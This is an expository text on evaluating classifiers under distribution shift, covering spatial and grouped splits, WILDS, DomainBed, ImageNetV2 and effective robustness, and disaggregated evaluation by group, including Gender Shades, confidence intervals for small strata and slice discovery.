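Random splits are especially misleading when neighbouring cases resemble each other. In *Ten Architectures, One Error*, Faghih, Ashrafi and colleagues (2026) studied classifiers that sort each pixel of an aerial image of farmland into one of 16 types of land cover. Under a random split, 47.69% of the test pixels touched a training pixel, often in the same field. They compared the random split with a split into separate blocks of land, with unused strips between them.

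The scores are macro-F1, which combines missed cases and false alarms for each class and then averages the classes with equal weight. A method that copies the label of the most similar training pixel scored 0.929 on the random split and 0.819 on the blocks. Across ten classifiers trained on equal amounts of data, scores fell by an average of 0.147. SpectralFormer, a neural network, dropped from third place to eighth, behind two much older methods.

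Many image classifiers classify each pixel using a square of pixels around it. If the square extends r pixels in each direction, the squares around two pixels overlap unless the pixels are at least 2r + 1 apart, horizontally or vertically. For a 5 × 5 square, r = 2, so the pixels must be at least 5 apart. One of the published models uses a 25 × 25 square, which requires a separation of 25 pixels in a scene only 217 pixels wide. Faghih and colleagues therefore tested it with a smaller square, so the score they obtained is not for the published version.

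Ploton, Mortier and colleagues (2020), in *Spatial validation reveals poor predictive performance of large-scale ecological mapping models*, measured the distance over which such resemblance extends. Their model predicted forest biomass in central Africa from satellite and climate data. Because this is a regression task, they used R², the share of the variation that the model explains. R² was 0.53 with random splits and 0.14 when they held out whole geographic clusters. When they removed all training data within 50 km of each test point, R² was about 0.15, and beyond 100 km it was almost zero.

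A model that used only geographic coordinates did about as well as the original. The satellite and climate data were enough to identify a location to within about 25 km, so the original model could predict biomass from location, much as the pneumonia model could rank patients by which hospital they came from.

The same problem arises with repeated measurements of one person and with consecutive video frames. *Evaluating Near-Perfect Accuracy Claims in Machine-Learning-Based Leak Detection for Two-Phase Pipelines* (2026) cites a study of human movement in which the score fell from 0.91 to 0.66 when the researchers held out whole participants. In *Beyond the Performance Illusion*, Patil, Jain and Krishnan (2026) compared each validation frame of drone footage with its most similar training frame. Random splits divided many near-duplicates between the two sets, and keeping similar scenes in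 the same set removed 98.5% of this leakage.

A split can also be too strict. Linnenbrink, Nowosad and Meyer (2026), in *Moving beyond spatial and random cross-validation in environmental modelling*, point out that if training points lie at random across the area to be mapped, most of the map is close to a training point. Holding out large blocks then tests the model farther from its training data than most of the map is, and underestimates its accuracy. They recommend choosing the split so that the distances from test points to training points match the distances from the places of use to training points. By the same reasoning, a hospital group that will use a classifier only at the hospitals where it collected the training data has little reason to hold out whole hospitals.

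### WILDS

*WILDS* (Koh, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020) collects ten datasets with grouped splits of this kind. The table gives results for standard models of the time on six of them. Higher is better on every measure.

| Dataset and task | New in the test set | Measure | Comparison score | Score on new units |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| iWildCam, animal species | Cameras | Macro-F1 | 47.0 | 31.0 |
| Camelyon17, tumour tissue | Hospital | Accuracy | 93.2 | 70.3 |
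| RxRx1, genetic treatment of cells | Laboratory batches | Accuracy | 39.8 | 29.9 |
| GlobalWheat, wheat heads | Countries | Accuracy | 63.3 | 49.6 |
| FMoW, land use by satellite | Years | Accuracy in worst region | 48.6 | 32.3 |
| Py150, code completion | Software projects | Accuracy on method and class names | 75.4 | 67.9 |

If wheat grows more densely in the test countries, a detector will do worse there even if it trained on local images. The difference between its scores in the training and test countries would then include the effect of harder images as well as the effect of the shift. For wheat, cells and land use, Koh and colleagues therefore trained a second model on a mixture that included data from the test units, and scored both models on test data from those units. The 13.7-point difference for wheat is therefore due to the lack of training images from those countries. For Camelyon17,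 the score used for comparison comes from the training hospitals, so some of the 22.9-point difference may reflect harder images.

Koh and colleagues only included datasets with a large drop in performance, so these gaps do not show how often a change of place or time lowers performance. The datasets they left out include street scenes from new locations and restaurant reviews from new users, where accuracy hardly fell.

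Later models score higher on some of the same tests. *Proposal2Adapter* (2026) reports a macro-F1 on iWildCam of 35.2 for a version of CLIP after ordinary further training, and 39.2 for a method that also adapts to a few images from each new camera. On FMoW, the adapted model scored 46.5% in the worst region, close to the older comparison score of 48.6%. The gap may still be open, because a stronger model trained on images from the later years would probably also beat 48.6%.

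### DomainBed and choosing a model on the test data

Researchers have designed many training methods to reduce such losses. *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) compared them under equal conditions in a testbed called DomainBed. It has seven image collections, each divided into domains, which are sets of images from one source or in one style. One collection contains photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches of the same kinds of object. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz held out each domain in turn and trained on the others.

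They trained 45,900 networks to compare ordinary training, which minimises the average error, with eight methods intended for new domains. When they chose settings using only the training domains, ordinary training averaged 67.0% and the best alternative 67.2%. Koh and colleagues similarly found that three special methods gave little or no improvement on the WILDS datasets with new cameras and hospitals. Papers on newer methods report moderate gains. On DomainBed's wildlife-camera images, *Connecting Domains and Contrasting Samples* (2025) reports 47.8% for ordinary training and 53.7% for its own method.

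Such comparisons depend heavily on how the researcher chooses the final model. Every method has settings, such as the learning rate, and choosing the ones that do best on the held-out domain uses information the researcher would not have if the domain were really new. The effect is clearest on DomainBed's coloured digits, where the link between colour and label reverses in one domain. The table compares ordinary training with invariant risk minimisation (IRM), which favours features that have the same relation to the label in every training domain.

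| Data used to choose the settings | Ordinary training | IRM |
|---|---|---|
| Training domains | 52.0% | 51.8% |
| Test domain | 58.5% | 70.2% |

A researcher who tuned IRM on the test domain and ordinary training on the training domains would report an 18-point gain for IRM over ordinary training, but would find no gain if both were tuned on the training domains.

Choosing a model and scoring it on the same images adds another error. Suppose 20 models each have a true accuracy of 70% and are scored on 500 images. The standard error is √(0.7 × 0.3 / 500), or about 2 points, so the highest of 20 independent scores would average about 74%. The models share the test images and make many of the same mistakes, so the inflation is usually smaller, but the highest score is still too high.

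Koh and colleagues avoid both problems by using a separate validation set with its own shift. For iWildCam, this set comes from cameras that appear in neither the training nor the test set. A customer who already has some labelled data from the new site can reasonably use it to choose a model. Liu and colleagues found that even a small amount helped considerably on census data. The customer then needs other data from the site for the final test.

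### ImageNetV2

In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) collected a new test set while trying to keep the conditions the same. Researchers had been tuning classifiers on the same ImageNet test images for almost ten years, so the published scores might have been too high. Recht and colleagues returned to Flickr, the source of the original images, for pictures from a similar period, and gave paid workers nearly the same instructions as before. The new test set, ImageNetV2, has 10,000 images.

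Accuracy fell by 11 to 14 percentage points. The best classifier fell from 82.9% to 72.2%, and AlexNet, from 2012, from 56.5% to 44.0%. Later classifiers lost slightly less than earlier ones, and the ranking hardly changed. This suggests that tuning on the old test images did not cause the drop, because the later classifiers had gone through the most tuning and would have lost the most.

The selection of images had a much larger effect. At least ten workers judged each candidate image, and Recht and colleagues recorded the share who agreed that it showed the intended object. Their main test set matched the agreement measured for the original images. They also built two easier sets from the same pool, one of images with at least 70% agreement and one of those with the most agreement. All three sets had correct labels, but compared with the original test, average accuracy was 11.8 points lower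 on the main set, 3.2 points lower on the 70% set, and 2.1 points higher on the set with the most agreement.

*Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2020) then found a flaw in how the new images had been matched to the originals. Ten workers give only a rough estimate of how often people would accept an image. If eight of them accept it, the true rate might be 70% or 90%, and in a pool with many unclear images the lower figure is more likely. The new images were therefore less recognisable than the originals. After more measurements and a statistical correction, only about 3.6 points of the 11.7-point drop in accuracy remained unexplained.

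Later classifiers have recovered much of the loss. In *Model soups* (2022), Wortsman, Ilharco and colleagues averaged the weights of several versions of a large network and reached 90.9% on ImageNet and 84.2% on ImageNetV2.

### Effective robustness

A classifier may do better on ImageNetV2 because it handles the change well or simply because it is better at recognising objects. Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, separated the two by first fitting a curve through the scores of many ordinary classifiers. The curve predicts accuracy on the shifted test from accuracy on the standard one. Effective robustness is the difference between the measured and predicted accuracy:

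effective robustness = a_new − β(a_standard)

where β is the fitted curve. For ImageNetV2, Recht and colleagues first fitted a straight line, a_new = 1.11 × a_standard − 20.2, with both accuracies in per cent. That line predicts a negative accuracy for any classifier below 18%. They obtained a better fit on the probit scale, which uses the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution, Φ⁻¹. On this scale 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes about 1 and 97.7% becomes about 2. The line is then

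Φ⁻¹(a_new) = u × Φ⁻¹(a_standard) + v

The line through AlexNet and the best classifier in the 2019 comparison has roughly u = 0.94 and v = −0.305. A ResNet-101 and the largest CLIP model from 2021 both score 76.2% on ImageNet. Since Φ⁻¹(0.762) = 0.713, the line predicts 0.94 × 0.713 − 0.305 = 0.365 for both, or 64.2% accuracy on ImageNetV2. ResNet-101 scored 64.3%, almost exactly the predicted accuracy. CLIP scored 70.1%, so its effective robustness is 5.9 points.

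A classifier with high effective robustness can still be a poor choice. One with 60% accuracy on ImageNet and 52% on ImageNetV2 would be 4.7 points above the line but would make more errors than ResNet-101 on both tests.

Recht and colleagues offer a simple model of how a straight line could arise. Each classifier has a skill s, and each image has a difficulty drawn from a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ². The chance of a correct answer is Φ(s − difficulty). Averaging over the images gives an accuracy of

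Φ((s − μ) / √(σ² + 1))

Applying Φ⁻¹ to the accuracy gives (s − μ) / √(σ² + 1), which is linear in s for every test set. Accuracies on two test sets therefore lie on a straight line on the probit scale. If the new images are harder on average but equally varied in difficulty, the line has a slope of 1 and lies below the diagonal. Recht and colleagues present this model as an illustration, not an explanation. It assumes that the same skill determines accuracy on both test sets, which is false if some classifiers rely on a shortcut that works on only one of them.

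Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy on the Line*, found a nearly linear relation between models' accuracy on the original and shifted test sets for many other shifts, including the new cameras in iWildCam and the later years in FMoW. The relation was much weaker on Camelyon17.

### Whether corruption scores predict other shifts

Testing on ImageNet-C's artificial corruptions could save researchers from collecting new photographs if the same classifiers resisted both kinds of change. Taori and colleagues checked this with 204 ImageNet classifiers and 213 test conditions. After accounting for standard accuracy, they found that classifiers robust to artificial changes were little or no more robust to newly collected images. Training on larger and more varied data was the main thing that helped, though not on every test.

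Recht and colleagues had seen a limited example on CIFAR-10, a set of small images. They tested a classifier trained to resist tiny, deliberately misleading changes to its input. Its accuracy on their new CIFAR-10 images was almost exactly what the line predicted from its accuracy on the original test set, so the training had given it no extra robustness to the change of test set.

Artificial changes can still be useful when they resemble the change expected in practice. Koh and colleagues cite evidence that training with added blur improves accuracy on naturally blurred photographs. A blur test can therefore help a tester who expects blurred pictures, but an average result over 15 corruptions is weak evidence of how a classifier will perform on data from another country or decade.

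### When better standard accuracy means worse accuracy elsewhere

The line can also slope downwards. Suppose doctors' marks on X-rays agree with the diagnosis in 95% of the standard test images but in only 10% of images from a new hospital, while real signs of disease give the right answer 85% of the time in both places. A classifier that relies on the marks for 20% of its images, and on real signs for the rest, will be 87% accurate on the standard test and 70% accurate at the new hospital. One that relies on the marks for 60% of its images will score 91% and 40%, so choosing the classifier with the higher standard score would mean choosing the one that is much less accurate at the new hospital.

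The reversal appears in this example only if the marks are more reliable than the real signs in the standard test and less reliable in the new one. If the marks agreed with the diagnosis in 90% of the new hospital's images, the second classifier would be better on both tests. The comparison must also include classifiers that rely on the marks to different degrees. If they all relied on the marks equally and differed only in how well they read the real signs, the line would slope upwards again.

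In *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets*, Teney, Lin and colleagues (2023) reported real cases where higher in-distribution accuracy went with lower out-of-distribution accuracy. They trained classifiers to use different features, and on Camelyon17 some that were more accurate at the training hospitals were less accurate at the new one. Earlier comparisons could miss this because they used classifiers trained with similar methods. In *Accuracy on the wrong line* (2024), Sanyal, Hu and colleagues showed that wrong labels in the training data, combined with nuisance features, can also produce this negative correlation.

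A strong upward line may therefore reflect the benchmark as much as the classifiers. Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025) argue in *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* that such a benchmark is a poor test of whether classifiers avoid shortcuts, because it does not penalise using them.

### WhyShift: census and traffic tables

Liu and colleagues built WhyShift, a testbed that shows how far the relation can weaken in tabular data. They ran 22 training methods with 200 settings each on five datasets, for more than 86,000 model configurations. Concept shift accounted for most of the loss in most of the pairs they examined, but its share varies widely across the seven selected cases in the table. R² is the share of the variation in target accuracy that a straight line explains.

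| Prediction, with source and target | Fall in accuracy (points) | Share due to concept shift | R² |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income, younger to older people | 11.2 | 0% | 0.84 |
| Public health insurance, 2010 to 2017 | 6.4 | 13% | 0.75 |
| Accident severity, California to Oregon | 21.6 | 60% | 0.04 |
| Public health insurance, Nebraska to Louisiana | 16.5 | 62% | 0.38 |
| Change of address, Mississippi to Hawaii | 8.3 | 82% | 0.37 |
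| Income, California to Puerto Rico | 10.3 | 89% | 0.19 |
| Long taxi ride, New York to Bogotá | 16.1 | 100% | 0.51 |

The line fits best in the two cases with the least concept shift. The other five follow no regular order, so the share of concept shift does not predict the fit precisely. The first case is also the artificial one, in which the age groups are reversed.

Concept shift limits importance weighting, which gives each source test case the weight w(x) = q(x) / p(x), its frequency in the target data divided by its frequency in the source data. Suppose 60% of Californians with a certain education, job and working week earn over $50,000, but only 30% of Puerto Ricans with the same record do. A classifier that predicts a high income for this record is right 60% of the time in California and 30% of the time in Puerto Rico. Changing the record's weight cannot turn the 60% into 30%. Training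 methods that only reweight the source data have the same limitation.

Better data helped more. Liu and colleagues suspected that knowledge of English affected incomes differently in California and Puerto Rico, so they added it to the data as a column. The loss between the two places shrank from about 10 points to about 2. The same column made no significant difference in South Dakota, so a tester has to look for the missing information separately for each target.

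### Models trained on data from the web

All these tests depend on knowing which conditions the training data contained. A test set of sketches is new to a classifier trained on ImageNet photographs, but a large web collection contains many sketches. Nobody outside OpenAI can check what CLIP's training data contained, because the company did not publish the images.

*SHED* (2026) reports that CLIP, without further training, scores 82.4% on a DomainBed collection of artworks, clip art, product pictures and photographs. Ordinary training reached 67.5% in the original DomainBed comparison. On DomainBed's wildlife-camera images, CLIP scores only 33.4%, against 47.2% for ordinary training on images from other cameras. The contrast may arise because clip art and product pictures are common on the web, while night pictures of half-hidden animals are much rarer, although the models also differ in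 size and design.

In *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?*, Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2024) tested whether CLIP does well because its training data contains images similar to the test images. They started with an open web collection and, for each test set, removed the images that resembled it more closely than ImageNet's training images do. CLIP models trained on the remaining images lost accuracy on some tests, but overall accuracy remained high, so these similar images explain only part of CLIP's success.

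Removing a whole style from the training data had a larger effect. For *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* (2024), Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues built one training collection of only natural photographs and another of only renditions, such as drawings and paintings. Models trained on photographs alone did much worse on renditions than models trained on a mixture of the same size. A sketch of a different dog can evidently help a model recognise sketched dogs, even if it is too unlike the test images for a near-duplicate search to find it. Testers therefore have to search the training data for other examples of a condition, as well as for copies of the test images, before they call the condition new.

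### Deepfake-Eval-2024

When the training data are secret, a tester can collect material that appeared after the model was trained. Chandra, Murtfeldt and colleagues (2025) used a similar approach to test detectors of deepfakes, which are images, audio and video generated or altered by AI. Their test set, *Deepfake-Eval-2024*, contains 45 hours of video, 56.5 hours of audio and 1,975 images that circulated online in 2024. The material came from social media and from users of a deepfake-detection website, and covers 88 websites and 52 languages.

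Leading open-source detectors had done well on earlier research datasets, many of which contain fakes from a few known generators. On the new collection, their AUC was 50% lower for video, 48% lower for audio and 45% lower for images. Drops this large leave the detectors of little use for telling real from fake. Commercial detectors and open-source detectors further trained on part of the new collection did better, but neither group matched the estimated accuracy of human forensic analysts.

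The collection changes the generators, languages, subjects and file compression at once, so we cannot tell from the overall fall which of them matters most. People also tend to submit material they already find suspicious, so a detector's false alarm rate may be higher on the genuine videos they submit than on ordinary holiday clips, and the share of fakes in the collection is not an estimate of their share online. The further training used material from the same year as the test, so the improved scores may not hold for fakes made with the generators of 2026.

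## Results broken down by group and condition

Overall accuracy on a new test set can hide a condition under which the classifier rarely works. A detector could fail on several of the rarer languages in Deepfake-Eval-2024, for example, and still have high average accuracy. To find such failures, a tester has to score each group or condition separately. Fairness researchers call this disaggregated evaluation.

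### Stratified evaluation step by step

Barocas, Krones and colleagues (2021), in *Designing Disaggregated Evaluations of AI Systems*, point out that the results depend on many design choices, and argue that testers should document them. A tester can settle most of these choices before seeing any results:

1. List and define the strata, including combinations such as night images from the oldest camera. Someone who picks strata after looking at the errors can nearly always find a bad one.
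2. Collect enough cases in each stratum. Estimating an accuracy near 90% to within 5 percentage points takes about 140 independent cases, and to within 3 points about 380.
3. Run the same classifier at the same threshold on every case, and count the inputs that it fails to process.
4. Report the number of cases, the accuracy and a 95% interval for each stratum.
5. State the share of each stratum in any total.

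Random sampling is an inefficient way to fill a rare stratum. If 1% of patients have a certain fracture, a tester needs about 14,000 random patients to find 140 who have it. It is more efficient to seek out these patients and then give them a weight of 1% in the total. This requires records of which stratum each case belongs to. *Recommendations on compiling test datasets for evaluating artificial intelligence solutions in pathology* therefore advises keeping this information with the images, and notes that results on subsets are an important requirement for approval by the US Food and Drug Administration.

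### Worst-group accuracy, the average and the gap

Worst-group accuracy is the lowest accuracy among the declared strata, min(a₁, …, aₖ). The gap is the highest accuracy minus the lowest. The table compares three invented classifiers on wildlife images, 90% of which were taken during the day. Classifier A is the one from the earlier example.

| Classifier | Day | Night | Average | Worst group | Gap |
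|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 98% | 70% | 95.2% | 70% | 28 points |
| B | 92% | 85% | 91.3% | 85% | 7 points |
| C | 75% | 75% | 75.0% | 75% | 0 points |

Classifier A has the highest average accuracy, B has the highest worst-group accuracy, and C has the smallest gap between groups. But C is less accurate than B both by day and by night, so a small gap is not a good enough reason to choose a classifier. Worst-group accuracy is the safest guide when the mix of groups in use is unknown, because overall accuracy cannot fall below it as long as accuracy within each group stays the same.

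Worst-group accuracy depends on how finely the tester divides the data. A group's accuracy is the weighted average of its subgroups' accuracies, so splitting a group can lower the worst-group accuracy but never raise it. Two classifiers can be compared on this measure only if the testers used the same groups.

### Gender Shades

The best-known stratified evaluation, *Gender Shades* (Buolamwini and Gebru, 2018), tested software that labels a photographed face as male or female. It covered products from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Face++, tested in April and May 2017. Existing test sets contained few darker-skinned women. For example, they made up 4.4% of the people in IJB-A, a US government benchmark.

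Buolamwini and Gebru collected official portraits of 1,270 members of parliament from Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Iceland, Finland and Sweden. A dermatologist assigned each person one of the six Fitzpatrick skin types. Buolamwini and Gebru then merged the types into two groups, lighter and darker, because a label judged from a photograph can easily be off by one type.

| Group | People | Microsoft errors | Face++ errors | IBM errors |
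|---|---|---|---|---|
| Darker women | 271 | 20.8% | 34.5% | 34.7% |
| Darker men | 318 | 6.0% | 0.7% | 12.0% |
| Lighter women | 296 | 1.7% | 6.0% | 7.1% |
| Lighter men | 385 | 0.0% | 0.8% | 0.3% |
| Everyone | 1,270 | 6.3% | 10.0% | 12.1% |

The paper labels these rates as one minus the positive predictive value, but the numbers are consistent only if each is the share of a group that the product misclassified.

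Results by gender alone or skin type alone would have understated the error rate for darker-skinned women. IBM's product misclassified 20.3% of women and 22.4% of darker-skinned people, but 34.7% of darker-skinned women. The overall error rate also depends heavily on each group's share of the test set. If the error rates for the four combinations of gender and skin type stayed the same on a test set with IJB-A's proportions, IBM's overall error rate would be about 5.1% instead of 12.1%.

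Portraits from the European parliaments tended to be sharper than those from the African ones, so image quality might have explained the results. Buolamwini and Gebru checked this using only the South African portraits, which were consistent in pose and lighting. Microsoft's product misclassified 23.8% of the darker-skinned women in these portraits and no one else in them. Differences between countries' photographs are therefore unlikely to explain the results, but this does not show that skin colour itself causes the errors. Buolamwini and Gebru suggest that face shape or styles of presenting gender may contribute, and Balakrishnan and colleagues' results on generated, matched faces suggest that hair length, age and facial hair may too.

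When researchers repeated the audit in August 2018, the gap in error rate between the best and worst groups had fallen from 20.8 to 1.5 percentage points for Microsoft, from 33.7 to 3.6 for Face++, and from 34.4 to 16.7 for IBM. Amazon and Kairos, which the first audit had not covered, misclassified 31.4% and 22.5% of darker-skinned women and no lighter-skinned men. IBM had reported a 3.5% error rate for darker-skinned women on its own replica of the test, compared with 17.0% in the repeat audit, but it had counted only answers with more than 99% confidence. This difference shows why testers should report how many cases they exclude.

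Some freely available classifiers still show the same pattern. *Aesthetics as Structural Harm* (2026) tested three of them on faces from two versions of an image generator. InsightFace labelled 39.5% and 58.5% of the Black women correctly, and DeepFace 32.5% and 58.5%. FairFace scored at least 95.5% on women in every racial category. Google has stopped offering gender labels in its image-analysis service, according to *Towards Design Justice and Gender Perspectives* (2026).

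Press coverage often treated Gender Shades as a test of face recognition. Gbekevi, Vela Achu and colleagues (2023) note in *Analyzing the Impact of Gender Misclassification on Face Recognition Accuracy* that many people objected to this, because guessing a person's gender is a different task from deciding whether two photographs show the same person.

### Intervals for small strata

Microsoft's product made no errors on lighter-skinned men, but its true error rate may still be above zero. If the true rate is p, the chance of seeing no errors in n independent trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%:

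(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ −ln(0.05) / n ≈ 3 / n

For the 385 lighter-skinned men, the upper bound on the error rate is 0.8%. All three products also classified every lighter-skinned South African woman correctly, but there were only about 27 of them, so that result is consistent with an error rate of up to 11%.

If a small stratum contains errors, the usual formula of the estimate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors can give an interval that includes impossible values. For 18 correct answers out of 20, the interval runs from 77% to 103%. The Wilson interval, which takes into account that the standard error depends on the unknown true accuracy, runs from 70% to 97%.

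These formulas assume independent cases. Many images of one person are not independent, because a classifier that fails on one of them will probably fail on others. If each person supplies m cases and the errors on one person's cases have a correlation of ρ, then n cases carry about as much information as

n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

independent ones. Herlihy, Truong and colleagues (2024), in *A structured regression approach for evaluating model performance across intersectional subgroups*, analyse speech recognition on 4,282 recordings from only 105 speakers, or about 41 each. With a correlation of 0.1, the recordings would be worth about 860 independent ones. If each speaker's recordings all succeeded or failed together, they would be worth 105. A tester can allow for this by resampling whole people, instead of single recordings, when calculating the interval.

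### The worst of many strata

Suppose a classifier is 90% accurate in each of 20 strata, and the tester has 100 cases from each. The standard error of each stratum's measured accuracy is √(0.9 × 0.1 / 100), or 3 points. The lowest of the 20 results averages about 84% and the highest about 95%, so the tester will typically see a gap of 11 points even though the true accuracies are equal.

Lum, Zhang and Bower (2022), in *De-biasing "bias" measurement*, examined six common summaries of the differences between groups, including the gap, and found that all of them exaggerate. For the variance they derive the exact size of the error:

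expected observed variance = true variance + (1/K) Σ σₖ²

Here K is the number of groups and σₖ is the standard error in group k. In the example, the true variance is zero and each σₖ is 3 points, so the measured accuracies will have a standard deviation of about 3 points. Subtracting the average of the estimated σₖ² from the observed variance corrects this. Without the correction, accuracy may look more unequal across 40 languages than across 15 age groups only because each language has fewer cases.

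Bootstrap intervals, which come from repeatedly resampling the data, need a second correction because resampling adds more noise. Lum and colleagues simulated 100 groups of 50 people with a true accuracy of 80% in every group. The 95% bootstrap intervals never contained the true between-group variance, which was zero, even with the first correction. With both corrections, 99.7% contained it. On a real classifier of census incomes, the uncorrected intervals indicated clear differences between groups in the true positive rate, but the corrected intervals were consistent with equal rates.

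Testing each stratum for a shortfall creates a multiple comparisons problem. With 20 independent tests at the 5% level, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. The Bonferroni correction divides the level by the number of tests, here giving 0.25%. A stratum of 100 cases would then have to score below about 81%, instead of 84%, to count as significantly different from 90%. With this stricter threshold, the test would detect a stratum whose true accuracy is 84% only about one time in five. If more data are available, a better approach is to retest the worst strata on new cases, since a stratum that came last by chance will usually score higher the second time.

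### Pooling information across small groups

Splitting data by several attributes at once quickly produces very small groups. Herlihy and colleagues evaluated a model that predicts whether diabetes patients will return to hospital within 30 days. Of 5,000 patients, 2,689 were women, 620 were women over 80, and six were Hispanic women over 80. Almost half of the 32 combinations of sex, age and race had fewer than 25 patients.

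Testers often drop such groups or merge them into "other". Herlihy and colleagues instead estimate all the groups together by structured regression. Let Zₐ be the observed result in group a, σₐ its standard error and φₐ a list of the group's features. These include its sex, age band and race, an indicator for that exact combination, and averages such as the number of earlier hospital visits. The method chooses the coefficients θ₀ and θ that minimise

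Σₐ (θ₀ + θ·φₐ − Zₐ)² / σₐ² + λ Σⱼ |θⱼ|

The first term keeps the estimates close to the observed results, especially in large groups. The second penalises large coefficients. When λ is 0, the method returns the separate result for each group, and when λ is very large, it gives every group the same estimate. Herlihy and colleagues choose λ by cross-validation, which tests each value on data held back from the fitting. Their estimates were considerably more accurate than separate estimates for each group, especially for groups of 25 or fewer. The intervals were up to 20% narrower and still contained the true value about as often as they should. *SureMap* (2024) also pools information across groups that share attributes.

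Pooling can hide a failure in a small group. Empirical Bayes, a simpler method that performed about as well on this task, moves each result towards the overall average, and moves uncertain results furthest. Suppose average accuracy is 90%, true accuracies vary between groups with a standard deviation of 3 points, and a group scores 50%. The estimate is about 56% if the group has 600 people, but about 88% if it has six. For most groups of six, 88% is a sensible guess, but it is far too high if this group's true accuracy is 50%. Testers should therefore print the group's size and raw result next to the pooled one.

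Regression can also test whether the error rate for a combination of attributes exceeds what their separate effects predict. In Gender Shades, IBM's error rate was 11.7 points higher for darker men than for lighter men, and 6.8 points higher for lighter women than for lighter men. Adding both differences to the 0.3% error rate for lighter men predicts 18.8% for darker women, which is 15.9 points below the measured rate. Failing to detect a difference is much weaker evidence than finding one. Herlihy and colleagues found no significant variation between groups in the share of returning patients that the model missed, and they attribute this to small samples rather than to equal performance.

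### Strata that nobody labelled

A tester can only break results down by groups that someone has thought of and recorded. *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues, 2019) uses the term "hidden stratification" for unrecognised subsets within a class that can affect performance, and tries three ways of finding them.

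The most thorough way to break down results is to have an expert list the subtypes of a disease and label every test case. A hip-fracture model detected 98.1% of fractures overall, but only 91.1% of cervical fractures, which occur in one part of the hip, and 90.0% of fractures that were hard to see. Only 38 fractures were hard to see, so the 95% interval for that group is about 76% to 96%. On a set of limb X-rays, the AUC was 0.98 for images showing metal implants and 0.76 for those showing degenerative joint disease. Only 60% of the images with joint disease were correctly labeled "abnormal", so labeling errors may explain part of the lower AUC.

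An expert can instead look through the model's errors for a pattern. In the case of the network with the large gap that Pedersen and colleagues cite, a radiologist noticed that many of the collapsed lungs it had missed were in images without a chest drain. Drains, which treat the condition, appeared in 80% of the test images with a collapsed lung. The overall score therefore mostly reflected patients who had already been treated, who are in less danger than those without a drain.

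Software can also search for the pattern. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues grouped the images of each class by the features the network computes, then compared the groups with the highest and lowest error rates. Among images of collapsed lungs, 17% in the high-error group had drains, against 84% in the low-error group. On the limb X-rays, the two groups contained similar shares of images with implants, so the search would have missed that stratum. *Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis* (2026) suggests that such searches can fail because training encourages networks to discard nuisance variables, so their features may not separate images by differences in how a machine recorded them.

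### How often discovered slices are real

Programs that search for coherent groups of errors are now called slice discovery methods. They return sets of images, and a person has to say what the images in each set have in common. In *Where Does My Model Underperform?*, Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues (2023) tested whether those descriptions are correct. They showed 15 computer science students slices from two programs, Domino and PlaneSpot, and random sets of misclassified images for comparison. Each student described the group on which an object detector seemed to fail. Johnson and colleagues then looked for other images that matched the description, and counted the description as correct if accuracy on those images was at least 20 points below the average for that object.

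Enough images were available to check 136 of the 180 descriptions, and 51% of those were correct. The share was 73% for Domino, 49% for PlaneSpot and 35% for the random errors, but only Domino's advantage over the random errors was statistically significant. The three students who saw the same slice all agreed on its description in just 25% of cases.

Descriptions of slices that looked more coherent were no more reliable. When at least 15 of the 20 images shown fitted a description, the description was correct 60% of the time, compared with 61% for all the descriptions from the two programs. The programs search for errors, so they may, for example, collect the few snowy photographs that the detector got wrong and leave out the many it got right. A tester who suspects that snow causes errors therefore needs a new sample of snowy photographs, chosen without looking at the detector's answers.

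*GH-ESD* (2025) adds a stricter check by testing whether errors become more common as images fit a slice's description more strongly. Real slices may still share a cause, so the number of slices is not a count of separate faults. In an experiment in *HiBug2* (2025), further training on one slice also improved accuracy on slices that overlapped with it.

To evaluate a program that searches for a model's failures, developers often plant known failures in a model and count how many the program finds. *Towards a More Rigorous Science of Blindspot Discovery in Image Classification Models* (2022) found that failures are easier to find when only one is planted, so tests with a single failure may overstate how well a program works on a model with several. Tests with planted failures also cannot show how many unknown failures remain in a real model.

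### Interpreting unequal results

After a tester shows that a difference between groups is real, the developer may object that the classifier is not at fault. Different base rates (how common the condition is in each group) can produce a difference by themselves. For example, a positive result on a medical test is less likely to be correct in a group where the disease is rarer, even if the test detects the same share of sick people and clears the same share of healthy people in both groups.

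Accuracy can also differ between groups because their cases differ in difficulty. Suppose the best possible classifier is right on 95% of clear cases and 60% of ambiguous ones, whichever group the patient belongs to. Its accuracy will be 91.5% in a group where 90% of cases are clear and 81% in a group where 60% are. Pfohl, Harris and colleagues (2025) show in *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness* that we should generally expect even an optimal classifier to perform unequally when groups differ in their inputs, base rates or relation between input and label.

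They propose a controlled comparison to find out which differences matter:

Tₐ = performance on group a − performance on everyone, reweighted to group a's mix

In the example, reweighting the whole population to 60% clear cases also gives 81% accuracy, so Tₐ is zero for the second group and its share of clear cases explains its lower accuracy. On US census data, reweighting by the recorded variables explained more of the differences between racial and ethnic groups when the task was predicting income than when it was predicting public health insurance.

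A bad classifier can also pass this comparison. If better training could have raised accuracy on ambiguous cases from 60% to 80%, Tₐ would still be zero, although the second group would gain twice as much as a group with 80% clear cases. Pfohl and colleagues acknowledge this limitation. They also warn that if people were selected for the data in a biased way, neither the raw nor the controlled comparison is reliable without further assumptions. Equal accuracy would not show that the classifier works equally well for both groups if, for example, doctors had missed the disease more often in one group and the test used their diagnoses as the correct answers.

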